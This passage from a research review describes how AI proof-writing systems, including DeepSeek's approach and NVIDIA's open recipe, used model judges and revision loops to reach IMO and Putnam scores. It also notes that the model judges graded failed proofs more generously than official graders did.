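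Human judgment thus shaped the early grades directly and the later ones only through the trained checkers and the spot checks. The contest results depended more directly on human judgment, because mathematicians graded the final proofs. For each problem, the system kept a pool of proofs and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90.

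He and colleagues also found that checking could keep improving a model where voting and confidence had failed, provided answers were easier to check than to produce. They call this evidence preliminary.

In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA largely followed DeepSeek's reward design but dropped the reward for self-assessment. During the contest, three versions of one model wrote 384 proofs for each problem, and two of them each judged every proof eight times. The system accepted a proof only if it received full marks in all 16 judgments. If none passed, the models revised the best proofs using the judges' criticisms.

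The system entered the 2026 Olympiad and scored 30 out of 42 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal. Official graders gave it full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. Its own judges had estimated a total of about 32, as did a separate panel of models that graded the proofs afterwards. Both sets of judges were more generous than the official graders only on the two problems it had failed. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a blind spot that the model judges share, which more votes from similar judges wouldn't remove.
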